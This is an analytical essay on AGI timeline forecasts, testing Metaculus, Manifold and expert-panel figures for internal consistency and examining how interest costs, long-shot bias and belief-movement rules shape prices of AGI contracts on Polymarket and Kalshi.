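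The rows could also represent three forecasters, each certain of one scenario. As a reply to the LessWrong post points out, even if the same people answered all three questions and each of them was consistent, the group's median gap need not equal the difference between its median dates. A group forecast combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that these two sources each accounted for about half of the variation in experts' AI forecasts.

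Comparing means would therefore be a better test, but Metaculus's figures don't allow it. In mid-2025, when the median gap was 29.9 months, Metaculus showed a 12.1% chance of a gap longer than 600 months, with no indication of how much longer. The published quartiles, at 8, 30 and 120 months, still give a minimum for the mean:

- 25% chance of 8 to 30 months: adds at least 2 months to the mean
- 25% chance of 30 to 120 months: adds at least 7.5
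- 12.9% chance of 120 to 600 months: adds at least 15.5
- 12.1% chance of more than 600 months: adds at least 72.6

The mean gap was therefore at least 98 months, more than three times the median. The median alone suggests that the forecasters expected a fast transition, but they also saw a substantial chance that it would take more than half a century. The mean dates are just as hard to estimate. Metaculus showed a 2.2% chance that weakly general AI would arrive after 2200, which alone adds almost four years to the mean.

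### Which gaps the dates allow

The quartiles of the two dates limit what the median gap can be. In the latest figures, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For general AI it runs from 26 March 2028 to October 2036.

Metaculus forecasters give a 75% chance that general AI arrives by October 2036, and a 75% chance that weakly general AI arrives after 23 September 2026. The chance that both are true is therefore at least 50%, since 75 + 75 − 100 = 50. If both are true, the gap between the two arrivals is at most about 120 months, so the median gap is also at most about 120 months.

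The same reasoning gives a lower limit. There is a 75% chance that weakly general AI arrives by 1 November 2029 and a 75% chance that general AI arrives after 26 March 2028, so the median gap cannot be below −19 months. A negative gap means general AI comes first, which the rules permit because a system could build the car and pass the exams without anyone testing it on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

These quartiles are compatible with any median gap between −19 and 120 months, and 28.1 months is well inside that range. A median of 130 months would have proved the forecasts incoherent, provided all three questions used the same definitions. An analyst with the complete probability distributions could narrow the range, but not to a single number.

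A sharper test is possible when reaching one milestone also means reaching another. In October 2025, Metaculus also had a question on how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent "oracle" would appear, usually meaning an AI that only answers questions. If any superintelligent AI would also count as an oracle, the first oracle cannot arrive later than the first superintelligent AI, so each quartile of the oracle forecast should be no higher than the same quartile of the superintelligence forecast.

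| Months after weak AGI | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent oracle | 5.0 | 22.4 | 159 |
| Superintelligent AI | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 |

The upper quartiles are in the wrong order. Forecasters saw a 25% chance that the oracle would take more than 159 months, but the same chance that the more capable system would take more than 135. Unlike the puzzle on LessWrong, this is a real contradiction between the two group forecasts if, as the names suggest, the more capable system would also qualify as an oracle. It doesn't show that any individual made a mistake, because 240 people had answered the oracle question and 332 had answered the other.

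### Different people, old forecasts and unclear definitions

The arithmetic of medians could explain the whole 57-month difference, but other causes probably contributed. The most obvious is that different people answered the questions. About 1,800 people have forecast the date of weakly general AI and 1,900 the date of general AI, but only 357 have forecast the gap. At least four in five of the people who forecast each date therefore have no influence on the gap forecast. People who seek out the gap question, which is about superintelligence, may well expect faster progress than the rest.

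Old forecasts could also be a factor, since users forget to update them, as another reply on LessWrong points out. Between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, the time between the two median dates fell by 30 months, while the median forecast of the gap fell by less than five. That would happen if many people had revised their date forecasts but not their gap forecasts. It could also happen if they had become more optimistic about robots that build model cars but not about superintelligence.

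Unclear definitions can lengthen or shorten the forecast gap. Using superintelligence as the endpoint should lengthen it. But a forecaster who takes "weak AGI" to mean something more impressive than an AI that passes the four tests would start counting later, which would shorten it.

A difference in who answered seems the most likely of these explanations to matter. It would explain the strangest feature of the latest figures, that the typical wait for superintelligence is 28 months while the two easier milestones are 38 months apart. Metaculus could check this by comparing the dates given by people who answered the gap question with those given by everyone else.

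### Scoring incoherence when nobody can trade

On an exchange, an analyst can measure an inconsistency by the profit available from trading on it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extend this idea to unpaid forecasts by imagining a market maker who offers to trade at the forecaster's probabilities. A trader who moves the probability of an outcome from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀) dollars if that outcome occurs, which is a loss if the trader lowered the probability. Their arbitrage metric is the largest profit a trader could guarantee.

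Suppose that a forecaster gives a 50% chance that weakly general AI will arrive by September 2027 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. The second answer implies only a 40% chance that it will. The trader changes both answers to match a single probability *p* of arrival, and makes:

- ln(*p* ÷ 0.5) + ln(*p* ÷ 0.4) if the AI arrives in time
- ln((1 − *p*) ÷ 0.5) + ln((1 − *p*) ÷ 0.6) if it doesn't

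The guaranteed profit is highest when these amounts are equal, at *p* = 0.449. Either way the trader then makes about 0.01 dollars, or one cent. For any pair of answers *a* (it will happen) and *b* (it won't), the score is

*V* = −2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)]

Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so this forecaster narrowly fails. The 3-cent reversal in Kalshi's any-company ladder would score only about 0.0009. A gap of the same size scores higher when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057, because the second answer implies a 99% chance of an event that the first put at 89%.

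Their other score, the frequentist metric, tests whether random error could explain the inconsistency. It models a forecaster as someone who imagines *n* possible futures for each question and reports how often the event happens in them. With answers of 50% and 60%, and separate futures for each question, the total should vary around 100% with a standard deviation of √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ *n*), or 0.7 ÷ √*n*. The actual total of 110% is 0.1 too high, which is 0.14 × √*n* standard deviations. For a forecaster who imagined 100 futures, that is 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. For one who imagined 1,000, it is 4.5, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The metric leaves out √*n*, so the score here is 0.14.

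Both metrics need probabilities of yes-or-no events, so they can't score the three Metaculus medians directly. A few more questions would make the puzzle testable. The latest medians give a 50% chance of weakly general AI by 3 September 2027 and a 50% chance of general AI by 8 November 2030. Suppose a forecaster agrees with both. When asked for the chance of general AI by the 2030 date, she says 80% if weakly general AI has arrived by the 2027 date and 40% if it hasn't. Those answers imply an overall chance of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, which contradicts her 50%.

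Consistency would be a useful substitute for accuracy if consistent forecasters also turned out to be right more often. Paleka and colleagues tested this on forecasters built from eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that they generated from news articles, all of which resolved in mid-2024. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. These are the correlations between inconsistency and the Brier score:

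| Check | Arbitrage metric, Metaculus and Manifold questions | Arbitrage metric, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The frequentist metric did better over all ten checks, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional probability check was among the most informative, while the simplest check gave opposite results on the two sets of questions. Part of the relationship arises because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. But a model's error rate on a general knowledge test had weaker correlations with its Brier score, 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency probably adds some information.

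Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked a model related questions and replaced its answers with the ones an arbitrageur would choose. This made the model more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. A forecaster can also pass several checks by answering 50% to every question. Adjusting the Metaculus medians so that they agree would therefore be no reason to trust them more.

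These results come from language models answering questions that resolved within months, so they may not apply to human crowds forecasting AGI years ahead. Paleka and colleagues have also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether the relationship holds over a longer period.

### The same question on Manifold

Comparing platforms shows whether their forecasters disagree, but only if both groups are answering the same question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's rules for general AI. In April 2026 it showed an expected year of 2036.4, while the Metaculus median in June was February 2033.

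The Manifold figure is a mean, though, and on Metaculus late dates were much more spread out than early ones. The upper quartile was June 2041, more than eight years after the median, and the lower quartile was March 2029, four years before it. A distribution like that has a mean later than its median, so the two crowds may not disagree.

Manifold's own markets are less consistent with each other. *AGI When?* requires only that an AI pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, but in May 2026 it displayed 2046. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question requires a Turing test and three other tests, yet its date was almost ten years earlier. Adding requirements cannot make a milestone arrive sooner, so it should not lower the mean or the median date. The prices are therefore inconsistent unless the Turing test in *AGI When?* is much harder. It may be somewhat harder, since the market suggests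 criteria from a well-known bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, but a ten-year difference looks more like the result of a price that traders have neglected.

A series of Manifold markets by a user called RemNi defines AGI more loosely, as an AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Early in 2025, the series gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028, while Metaculus's median date for general AI was around the middle of 2030. RemNi's AGI didn't need a robot body, so the earlier date doesn't show that the forecasts disagree. The definition has since become less certain. RemNi deleted the account, and in the comments on RemNi's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* a moderator considered whether to require an AI that could replace a remote worker or one that could pass an extreme Turing test. The moderator disclosed having bet heavily against AGI in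 these markets.

### A later date from an expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its respondents expect AGI much later than Metaculus forecasters do. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

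LEAP's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Metaculus's dates include the chance that the milestone comes much later or never, so they should be compared with the date by which LEAP's overall probability reaches 50%. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the chance that it arrives by that date is 50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%. On the same assumption, the experts gave 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, and interpolating between these puts the date at about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

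LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% overall, while Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 75% chance by October 2036.

Much of this difference could come from the definitions. LEAP's AGI is easier to reach than Metaculus's general AI in one respect, because it needs no robot body. But it must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labor, and outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half of the panel must also agree that it exists. An AI could pass Metaculus's four tests and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant. Since either milestone could be reached without the other, no logical check can show that the LEAP and Metaculus forecasts contradict each other.

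The two crowds may also disagree about how fast AI is improving. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question and were only three years apart, but both groups may be more cautious than the people who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask LEAP's panel about Metaculus's four tests, or Metaculus users about LEAP's definition.

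Recent results suggest that LEAP's panel underestimates the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it less. These results are a reason to move LEAP's date earlier, but they do not show by how many years, because a model can improve quickly on software tasks long before it outperforms professionals in every office job.

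## Near-certain contracts below a dollar and the limits on returns

Forecasting on Metaculus is free, but a position on an exchange ties up money until it settles. For months in 2025, a No share in Polymarket's contract "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" cost about 96 cents. Read as a probability, that price implied a 4% chance that he would return that year. A trader certain that he wouldn't could have put $1,000 into No shares and collected about $1,042 at settlement, a return of 4.2%. Over a full year, that is about what a safe deposit at 4% would have paid. With eight months left, the same price worked out at 6.3% a year, which is better but still low for money held on a cryptocurrency exchange.

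Somebody bought the Yes shares at 4 cents, perhaps as a joke or hoping to resell them for more. Traders who thought those shares worthless had little reason to push the price lower, because doing so required locking up 96 cents for every 4 cents they hoped to gain.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, express this as a pricing equation:

price = expected payoff × *D*(*t*)

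Here *t* is the time until the winning shares pay out, and *D*(*t*) is what traders will pay today for a dollar that is certain to arrive then. If traders require a return of *r* a year, *D*(*t*) = e^(−*rt*). The settlement discount is 1 − *D*(*t*). For the Jesus contract, a *D* of 0.96 is enough to explain the price even if traders are certain of a one-dollar payoff.

### Measuring the discount

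A price of 96 cents could also mean that traders see a 4% risk and don't mind waiting. To separate the two explanations, Gebele and Matthes looked for contracts whose outcome was hardly in doubt. Of the 323,342 markets that Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025, they kept the 36,349 that ran for at least two weeks, had some trading and had one side at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They also dropped markets whose price later reversed sharply and, for the main estimate, sets of linked outcomes, where traders can get part of their money back early.

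They then took the highest prices at each length of time before settlement and called these the near-certainty frontier. They reasoned that traders doubted the outcomes with these prices least, so most of the gap below a dollar is payment for waiting. A frontier price of 98 cents 180 days before settlement, for example, implies a return of 4.2% a year. Because a single highest price may be a stale quote, they drew the frontier in three ways.

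They tested each version on 154,298 daily prices of 90 cents or more. Before any correction, every extra 100 days until settlement put the price about 1.7 cents further below the average payoff. Dividing each price by the estimated *D* removed between 48% and 88% of this effect:

| Frontier | Average discount per year | Reduction in the effect of waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest return (highest price) | 3.06% | 48% |
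| Lowest 0.1% of returns | 4.36% | 60% |
| Lowest 0.5% of returns | 6.89% | 88% |

Estimating the discount from one group of events and applying it to another gave slightly larger reductions, of 56% to 93%. This makes it unlikely that the correction works only because it was fitted to the prices it was tested on.

The 88% figure deserves less weight than the others, because assuming a larger discount removes more of the effect whether or not traders demand that discount. The correction also improved overall accuracy much less, reducing the squared gap between prices and actual frequencies by only 20% among contracts with more than 180 days to run.

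Several things could bias the estimate:

- **Remaining doubt.** If a No share at 96 cents has a 1% chance of losing, the true discount over a year is 3.1% and not 4.2%. Any doubt left in the frontier prices therefore makes the discount look too large. Doubt that grows with the time to settlement would also look like a payment for waiting.
- **Dropping reversals.** A buyer cannot know in advance which favorites will collapse. Long contracts have more time to do so, which means that removing the ones that did probably makes the surviving long-dated favorites look cheaper than they were.
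- **Quotes nobody could trade at.** The prices are midpoints between bid and ask, and in quiet markets they may be out of date. Choosing the highest of them favors errors that make the discount look too small.
- **Other costs.** The discount includes compensation for poor liquidity and for the risk that the exchange fails or settles a contract wrongly. It is not a pure interest rate.

Some independent evidence suggests that interest matters. Before the US election of November 2024, the 90-day discount tended to rise and fall with the interest paid on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, though the correlation was only 0.30. The link weakened around the election, when many people with no background in cryptocurrency joined Polymarket. The discount never followed US Treasury yields closely.

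Sets of linked outcomes provide better evidence, because conversion shortens the wait for payment without changing anyone's beliefs. If exactly one of seven outcomes must happen, No shares on six of them will pay at least $5 in total. Polymarket lets a trader convert those six shares into $5 in cash and a Yes share on the seventh outcome, so only the last dollar is tied up until the market resolves. If the wait for that dollar justifies a 4-cent discount, spreading the discount over six shares means that a near-certain No share should cost about 99.3 cents instead of 96. Gebele and Matthes found that No shares in linked sets did trade closer to a dollar, and that those in the larger sets came closest.

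In early November 2026, No shares on three unlikely valuations for Anthropic's stock market listing cost 99.4 to 99.8 cents on Polymarket, although the deadline was not until the end of 2027. Conversion may have kept the prices that high, but traders may also have expected the company to list long before the deadline. Holders of a yes-or-no contract on AGI can't convert their shares, because the contract has no set of rival outcomes.

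### Interest on locked money

An exchange can also shrink the discount by paying interest on collateral, the money that backs open positions. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 at 4.05% a year, and in early December 2026 it paid 3.50%. Only users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250 qualify, so someone whose whole account is $57 of No shares on AGI earns nothing.

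In March 2026, Polymarket listed 13 events as eligible for its 4% "holding reward". They all concerned elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, and did not include its AGI contract.

Both exchanges calculate interest on a position's current value. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents. She then earns interest on $250, not on the $500 she paid. A losing position therefore earns less interest as its price falls, and unlike a bank deposit, it may end up worth nothing.

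Polymarket pays its 4% reward only in listed markets, which could even make prices in unlisted markets less accurate. A trader can buy Yes and No together in a listed market for about a dollar and collect the 4% whatever the outcome. Gebele and Matthes point out that traders with that alternative may demand a higher return from contracts that earn no reward. They did not yet see a clear effect in the data, but the alternative makes 4% a reasonable minimum for the required return on Polymarket's AGI contract.

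### Beliefs at which nobody trades

The pricing equation works well for a share worth almost a dollar, but it cannot hold for both sides of a contract at once. If Yes and No were each discounted by 14%, anyone could buy the pair for 86 cents and immediately exchange it for a dollar on Polymarket. On a contract priced near 50 cents, a required return therefore creates a range of beliefs at which neither side is worth buying.

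Octagon AI, a site that republishes market data, showed Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 in late February 2026, with Yes at 48 cents and No at 57. The deadline was about 3.8 years away. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would turn each dollar into 1.04^3.8, or $1.16, by then. If *p* is her probability of an announcement and the exchange pays no interest:

- She buys Yes only if *p* is above 0.48 × 1.161 = 56%.
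- She buys No only if 1 − *p* is above 0.57 × 1.161 = 66%, which means *p* below 34%.

Anyone who puts the chance in the no-trade band, between 34% and 56%, is better off keeping her money in the bank. If the exchange paid the full 4% on the purchase price, the band would shrink to the bid-ask spread, 43% to 48%.

Later prices move the band without changing its width much. By early April, Solflare displayed the same contract at 44%. The table assumes that Yes cost 44 cents and that the two sides still totaled $1.05. The last row uses the June quotes for an announcement by any company before 2030, with Yes at the displayed 72 cents and No at 32 cents.

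| Contract | Years left | No interest | 3.5% interest | 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 3.8 | 34–56% | 42–49% | 43–48% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | 3.75 | 29–51% | 38–45% | 39–44% |
| Any company, June 2026 | 3.55 | 63–83% | 67–73% | 68–72% |

The band also narrows as the deadline approaches. In early December 2026 about three years remained, and at the February prices a trader earning no interest would have had a band of 36% to 54%.

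For a US trader who qualifies for Kalshi's interest and would otherwise keep the money in a savings account, locked capital hardly matters, and most of the cost comes from the spread. But many traders would otherwise buy stocks. Someone who requires 10% a year and earns 3.5% on Kalshi would not trade if they put the event's probability anywhere between 28% and 61%. Requiring a return above the safe rate raises the separate issue of compensation for risk.

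Say one person buys Yes at 48 cents and another buys No at 52 cents in a contract that pays no interest. If both require a return of 4% a year for 3.8 years, the buyers' estimates of their own chances of winning must add up to at least 116%. Either they disagree by at least 16 percentage points, or at least one of them is trading for some other reason, such as a plan to sell early.

The effect on low prices is more serious. At 4% a year, a dollar due in 3.8 years is worth 86 cents today. Nobody who requires that return will pay more than 86 cents for a No share, even if the event is impossible. A Yes price of up to 14 cents could therefore persist because no informed trader would be willing to correct it. Kalshi's 3.5% interest would reduce that ceiling to about 2 cents. A 10-cent quote on a distant milestone is better evidence of real belief on an exchange that pays interest than on one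 that doesn't.

### Yield if a side wins and expected return

Two different figures go by the name of "return" in these markets. The yield if a side wins is the profit on a share that pays out. The expected return also counts the chance that it pays nothing. For the February prices, and a trader who thinks an announcement before 2030 has a 45% chance, they look like this before interest:

| | Yes at 48¢ | No at 57¢ |
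|---|---|---|
| Yield if the side wins | 108% | 75% |
| The same yield per year, paid at the deadline | 21% | 16% |
| Expected return over the whole period | −6.3% | −3.5% |

Both sides appear to beat the stock market, and both lose money on average.

Some data sites annualize the yield a share would earn if its side won, which can produce very large figures. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 stood at 12% in early June 2026. A Yes share bought at 12 cents would have yielded 733% by the deadline if it won, or about 3,700% a year. If the chance of an announcement was 12%, the share's expected return was zero.

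Very short waits inflate the annualized return in the same way. After an outcome is known, some Polymarket traders buy winning shares at 99.9 cents from people who don't want to wait for settlement. Gebele and Matthes list one account whose typical trade of this kind earned an annualized 532%. The typical trade lasted about an hour and made 4 cents, and the account's nearly 35,000 such trades brought in $23,616 in total.

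An analyst can calculate almost exactly what Kalshi's AGI contract yields if No wins, because No buyers always wait until the deadline. If Yes wins, the yield is at least 21% a year, since an early announcement brings the payment forward. A share's expected return depends on a probability that the analyst doesn't know, but it cannot exceed the share's yield if it wins. This limit is useful for the Jesus contract, where the expected return on a No share bought at 96 cents and held was at most 4.2%. For a Yes share at 48 cents, the limit is 108%, which is too high to rule out much.

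The expected returns on the two sides of a contract also limit each other. At the February prices, buying both sides costs $1.05 and pays $1, a loss of 4.8%. So for any single belief about AGI, the expected returns on Yes and No, weighted by their prices, must average −4.8%. They can't both be positive, so a newsletter that recommends both sides to the same reader is wrong about at least one of them.

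### Long shots and distant deadlines

If waiting is costly, low-priced shares should be too expensive and high-priced ones too cheap, and these errors should grow with the time to settlement. The mispricing is known as the favorite-longshot bias, and researchers have documented it in betting on horses and sports since the 1940s. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) provides the early evidence that the errors grow with time, using more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. Prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline, but further from it, shares in unlikely events cost too much and shares in likely ones too little. Maresca puts the bias in that study at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

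Page and Clemen blamed the cost of tying up money, which is greater for the more expensive share. Suppose Yes costs 20 cents. A trader who thinks it is worth 22 cents can expect to make 2 cents on the 20 she pays, or 10%. A trader who thinks it is worth 18 cents can expect to make 2 cents on the 80 she pays for No, or 2.5%. If the money is locked up for a year and a bank pays 4%, only the first trader buys, so the price drifts upward.

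Studies of today's exchanges find the same general pattern, with many exceptions. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, cites work by Bürgi and colleagues that found a favorite-longshot bias in Kalshi contracts from all subject categories. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket lie closer to 50% when the deadline is far away, as one would expect from the cost of tying up money. But this compression toward 50% is strongest and most persistent in political contracts. The cost of tying up money for a year is the same for every subject, so something else must be affecting the prices of political contracts.

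Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They compared what buyers paid with what the shares eventually paid out. Purchases below 10 cents lost money on two measures and made money on a third:

| How they averaged the results | Below 10 cents | 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
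| Every dollar counts equally | −19.35% | +0.83% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.30% | +0.28% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.09% | +0.39% |

An event is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Long shots did worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most long-shot money. The 19% loss is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. The gains on favorites are small but appear on every measure.

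AGI contracts would normally belong to the Tech category. In that category, purchases below 10 cents lost 20.7% with each contract weighted equally and 18.9% with each dollar weighted equally, though the second figure could be due to chance. Favorites gained about 0.8% on both measures.

A modest settlement discount could produce numbers like these. Suppose an event has a 4% chance and buyers of No demand a 1% return for waiting, which is three months' interest at 4% a year. They will pay 0.96 ÷ 1.01, or about 95 cents, so Yes costs about 5 cents. On average, buyers of No earn 1% and buyers of Yes lose 19%, because the one-cent discount is about a fifth of the price of a Yes share.

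The match is suggestive, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did not adjust returns for how long buyers waited, and one of their tests counts against this explanation. In some events, sellers of long shots can share collateral across outcomes, so they need less cash. If the cost of locking up money caused the bias, buyers of long shots should have lost less in those events, but they didn't.

The bias also appears in contracts that settle within days or minutes. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) examines how mispricing in short-lived weather contracts changes as settlement approaches. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long shots in this category lost 25% when every contract was weighted equally but gained 25% when every dollar was. Three days' interest at 4% would explain a loss of less than 1% on a 4-cent share. Interest explains even less in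 Moshrefi's data, which cover 23 million Kalshi trades on American sports. People overpaid for long shots in the last ten minutes of ice hockey games, when teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won, though prices in the middle of the game were accurate.

Maresca tried to isolate the effect of waiting by having language models trade with each other in simulated markets. The models received the same information whether settlement was four days or two years away, and Maresca knew the true probability of each event. The longer wait added an average pricing error of only 0.72 percentage points, while an earlier theoretical model predicted about 6. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth that the models put into the market from 17% to 62%. Language models may be more disciplined than human traders, so the small size of the error is weaker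 evidence than the direction of the effects. The simulation suggests that interest helps mainly by attracting money, which the AGI contracts lack.

Discounting therefore explains much of why nearly certain, long-dated contracts trade below a dollar, probably half or more of the effect of waiting time on Polymarket. It explains much less of the general tendency to overpay for long shots. Both can affect the price of an AGI contract. In June 2026, with seven months left and no interest paid, a Polymarket trader who required a 4% annual return would have bought No at 88 cents only if she put the chance of an announcement below 10%, so about 2 of the 12 cents between that price and a dollar could have been discount. Kalshi's quote that month was 5 cents, a long-shot price. If its buyers did as badly as the average buyer of Tech long shots on Polymarket, the event's actual chance was about 4%.

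## How far a milestone price should move before it settles

The tests so far compare a price with other prices or with an interest rate. Another test uses the price's own history. A contract that trades at 14 cents today will settle at either nothing or a dollar. If the price is a sound probability, its starting point determines how much it should move before then, averaged over all the paths it could take.

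### Why the expected movement is *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a forecaster gives an announcement of AGI a 14% chance today but expects, on average, to give it 20% next week. She has no reason to wait and should say 20% now. A consistent forecaster's probability next week must therefore equal, on average, her probability today. A series with this property is called a martingale. Her probability can still be very likely to fall by next week, as long as a small chance of a large rise offsets the likely fall.

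Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, so one large jump counts for more than a series of small steps that add up to the same change. A price that falls from 14% to zero in one step has a movement of 0.14² = 0.0196. If it falls by one percentage point a day for 14 days, the movement is 14 × 0.01² = 0.0014.

Call the starting probability *p*₀ and the final one *p*ₜ, which is 0 or 1. The expected movement follows in four steps:

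1. The squared change from a probability *p* to the next one, *q*, is *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*².
2. On average *q* equals *p*, so the middle term averages −2*p*². The expected squared change is therefore the average of *q*² minus *p*².
3. Adding up all the periods cancels every square except the last and the first, which leaves the average of *p*ₜ² minus *p*₀².
4. Because *p*ₜ is 0 or 1, its square equals itself, and its average is *p*₀. The expected movement is *p*₀ − *p*₀², or *p*₀(1 − *p*₀).

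Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

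The result holds whether news arrives steadily, in bursts or all at the end. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) describes several possible patterns of news, and the average total is *p*(1 − *p*) under each of them. The pattern of news determines when a price moves, and luck determines whether a particular price moves more or less than the average.

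### A contract at 14% with 210 days left

Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 traded at about 12% in early June 2026, some 210 days before its deadline. For a contract at 14% with the same time left, the squared daily price changes should add up to an average of 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.12, by settlement. If news arrives evenly, that is 0.12 ÷ 210 = 0.00057 a day. The square root is 0.024, so the price should typically move by about 2.4 percentage points a day.

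*Volatility in Prediction Markets* (Xi, Moallemi and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of this kind from a model in which traders receive a stream of weak public signals about the outcome. For a contract priced at *p*, the variance of the next price change is *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the number of periods left. If a contract is still at 14% a week before its deadline, uncertainty that once had 210 days to resolve must resolve in seven, and the typical daily move rises to 13 percentage points.

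Traders might not get a stream of signals before an AGI announcement, though. If the hazard rate is constant and they learn nothing until OpenAI makes its announcement, a 14% chance over 210 days means about a 0.07% chance each day. The price then falls gradually towards zero as long as there is no announcement, because each day that passes leaves less time for one.

| Days left | Even news: typical daily move if the price is still 14% | Constant hazard: price if there is no announcement | Constant hazard: daily fall |
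|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 2.4 points | 14.0% | 0.06 points |
| 105 | 3.4 points | 7.3% | 0.07 points |
| 30 | 6.3 points | 2.1% | 0.07 points |
| 7 | 13 points | 0.5% | 0.07 points |

With a constant hazard rate, the price falls gradually to zero on 86% of paths, and its total movement is about 0.0001, less than a thousandth of the budget. On the other 14%, the price jumps to $1, and its total movement averages 0.86. The overall average is again 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.12.

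The standard deviation of the first day's price change is almost the same in both cases, at 2.4 points with even news and 2.3 with a constant hazard rate. But with even news the price moves visibly most days, while with a constant hazard rate it hardly moves until the day it jumps. An analyst therefore can't tell from the budget alone what a normal week looks like.

The real contract probably lies in between. A new OpenAI model might have an 80% chance of disappointing traders and lowering the price from 14% to 5%, and a 20% chance of impressing them and raising it to 50%. The average is still 14%, but that one launch would use about 27% of the budget.

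### How prices moved on Kalshi

Xi and colleagues tested their rule on hourly Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2026. For each hour, they used only earlier months' data to predict a range for the next hour's price, then scored the range on how narrow it was and whether it contained the actual price. The test covered about 6.8 million hourly observations from 41,348 contracts.

The rule has no adjustable parameters, but it scored 12% better than GARCH, a standard model that predicts volatility from a price's recent changes. Adding a term for the spread and trading volume increased the advantage to 15%. On another score, based directly on the predicted variance, the rule alone did about as well as GARCH, and only the version with the extra term was clearly better.

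Time remaining mattered most in the last two hours before settlement, when the simple rule beat the more complicated versions. With more than a day left, hourly volatility hardly depended on the time remaining, although under the rule it should be lower the further away the deadline is. At those horizons, the predicted movement came mostly from the spread and trading volume. The figure of 2.4 points a day for an AGI contract is therefore an extrapolation from the part of the data where the rule worked least well.

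Other research suggests that prices overreact when the outcome is far away. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that prices in sports betting and stock options moved too much early on and too little near the end. They attribute this to people overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence, as participants did in an experiment with 500 people, where they treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. Most daily news about AGI is weak evidence on whether OpenAI will announce it by a given date, so traders in these contracts might overreact to it.

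The rule also applies to two prices far apart in time, because the expected squared change over a longer stretch is the budget times the share of the remaining time that has passed. Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2030 had a displayed price of 57% in late March 2026 and 72% in June. About 77 of the remaining 1,375 days had passed, so the expected squared change was 0.57 × 0.43 × 77 ÷ 1,375 = 0.014, and a typical change was 12 points. A 15-point rise is therefore not unusual, even if both displayed prices were accurate.

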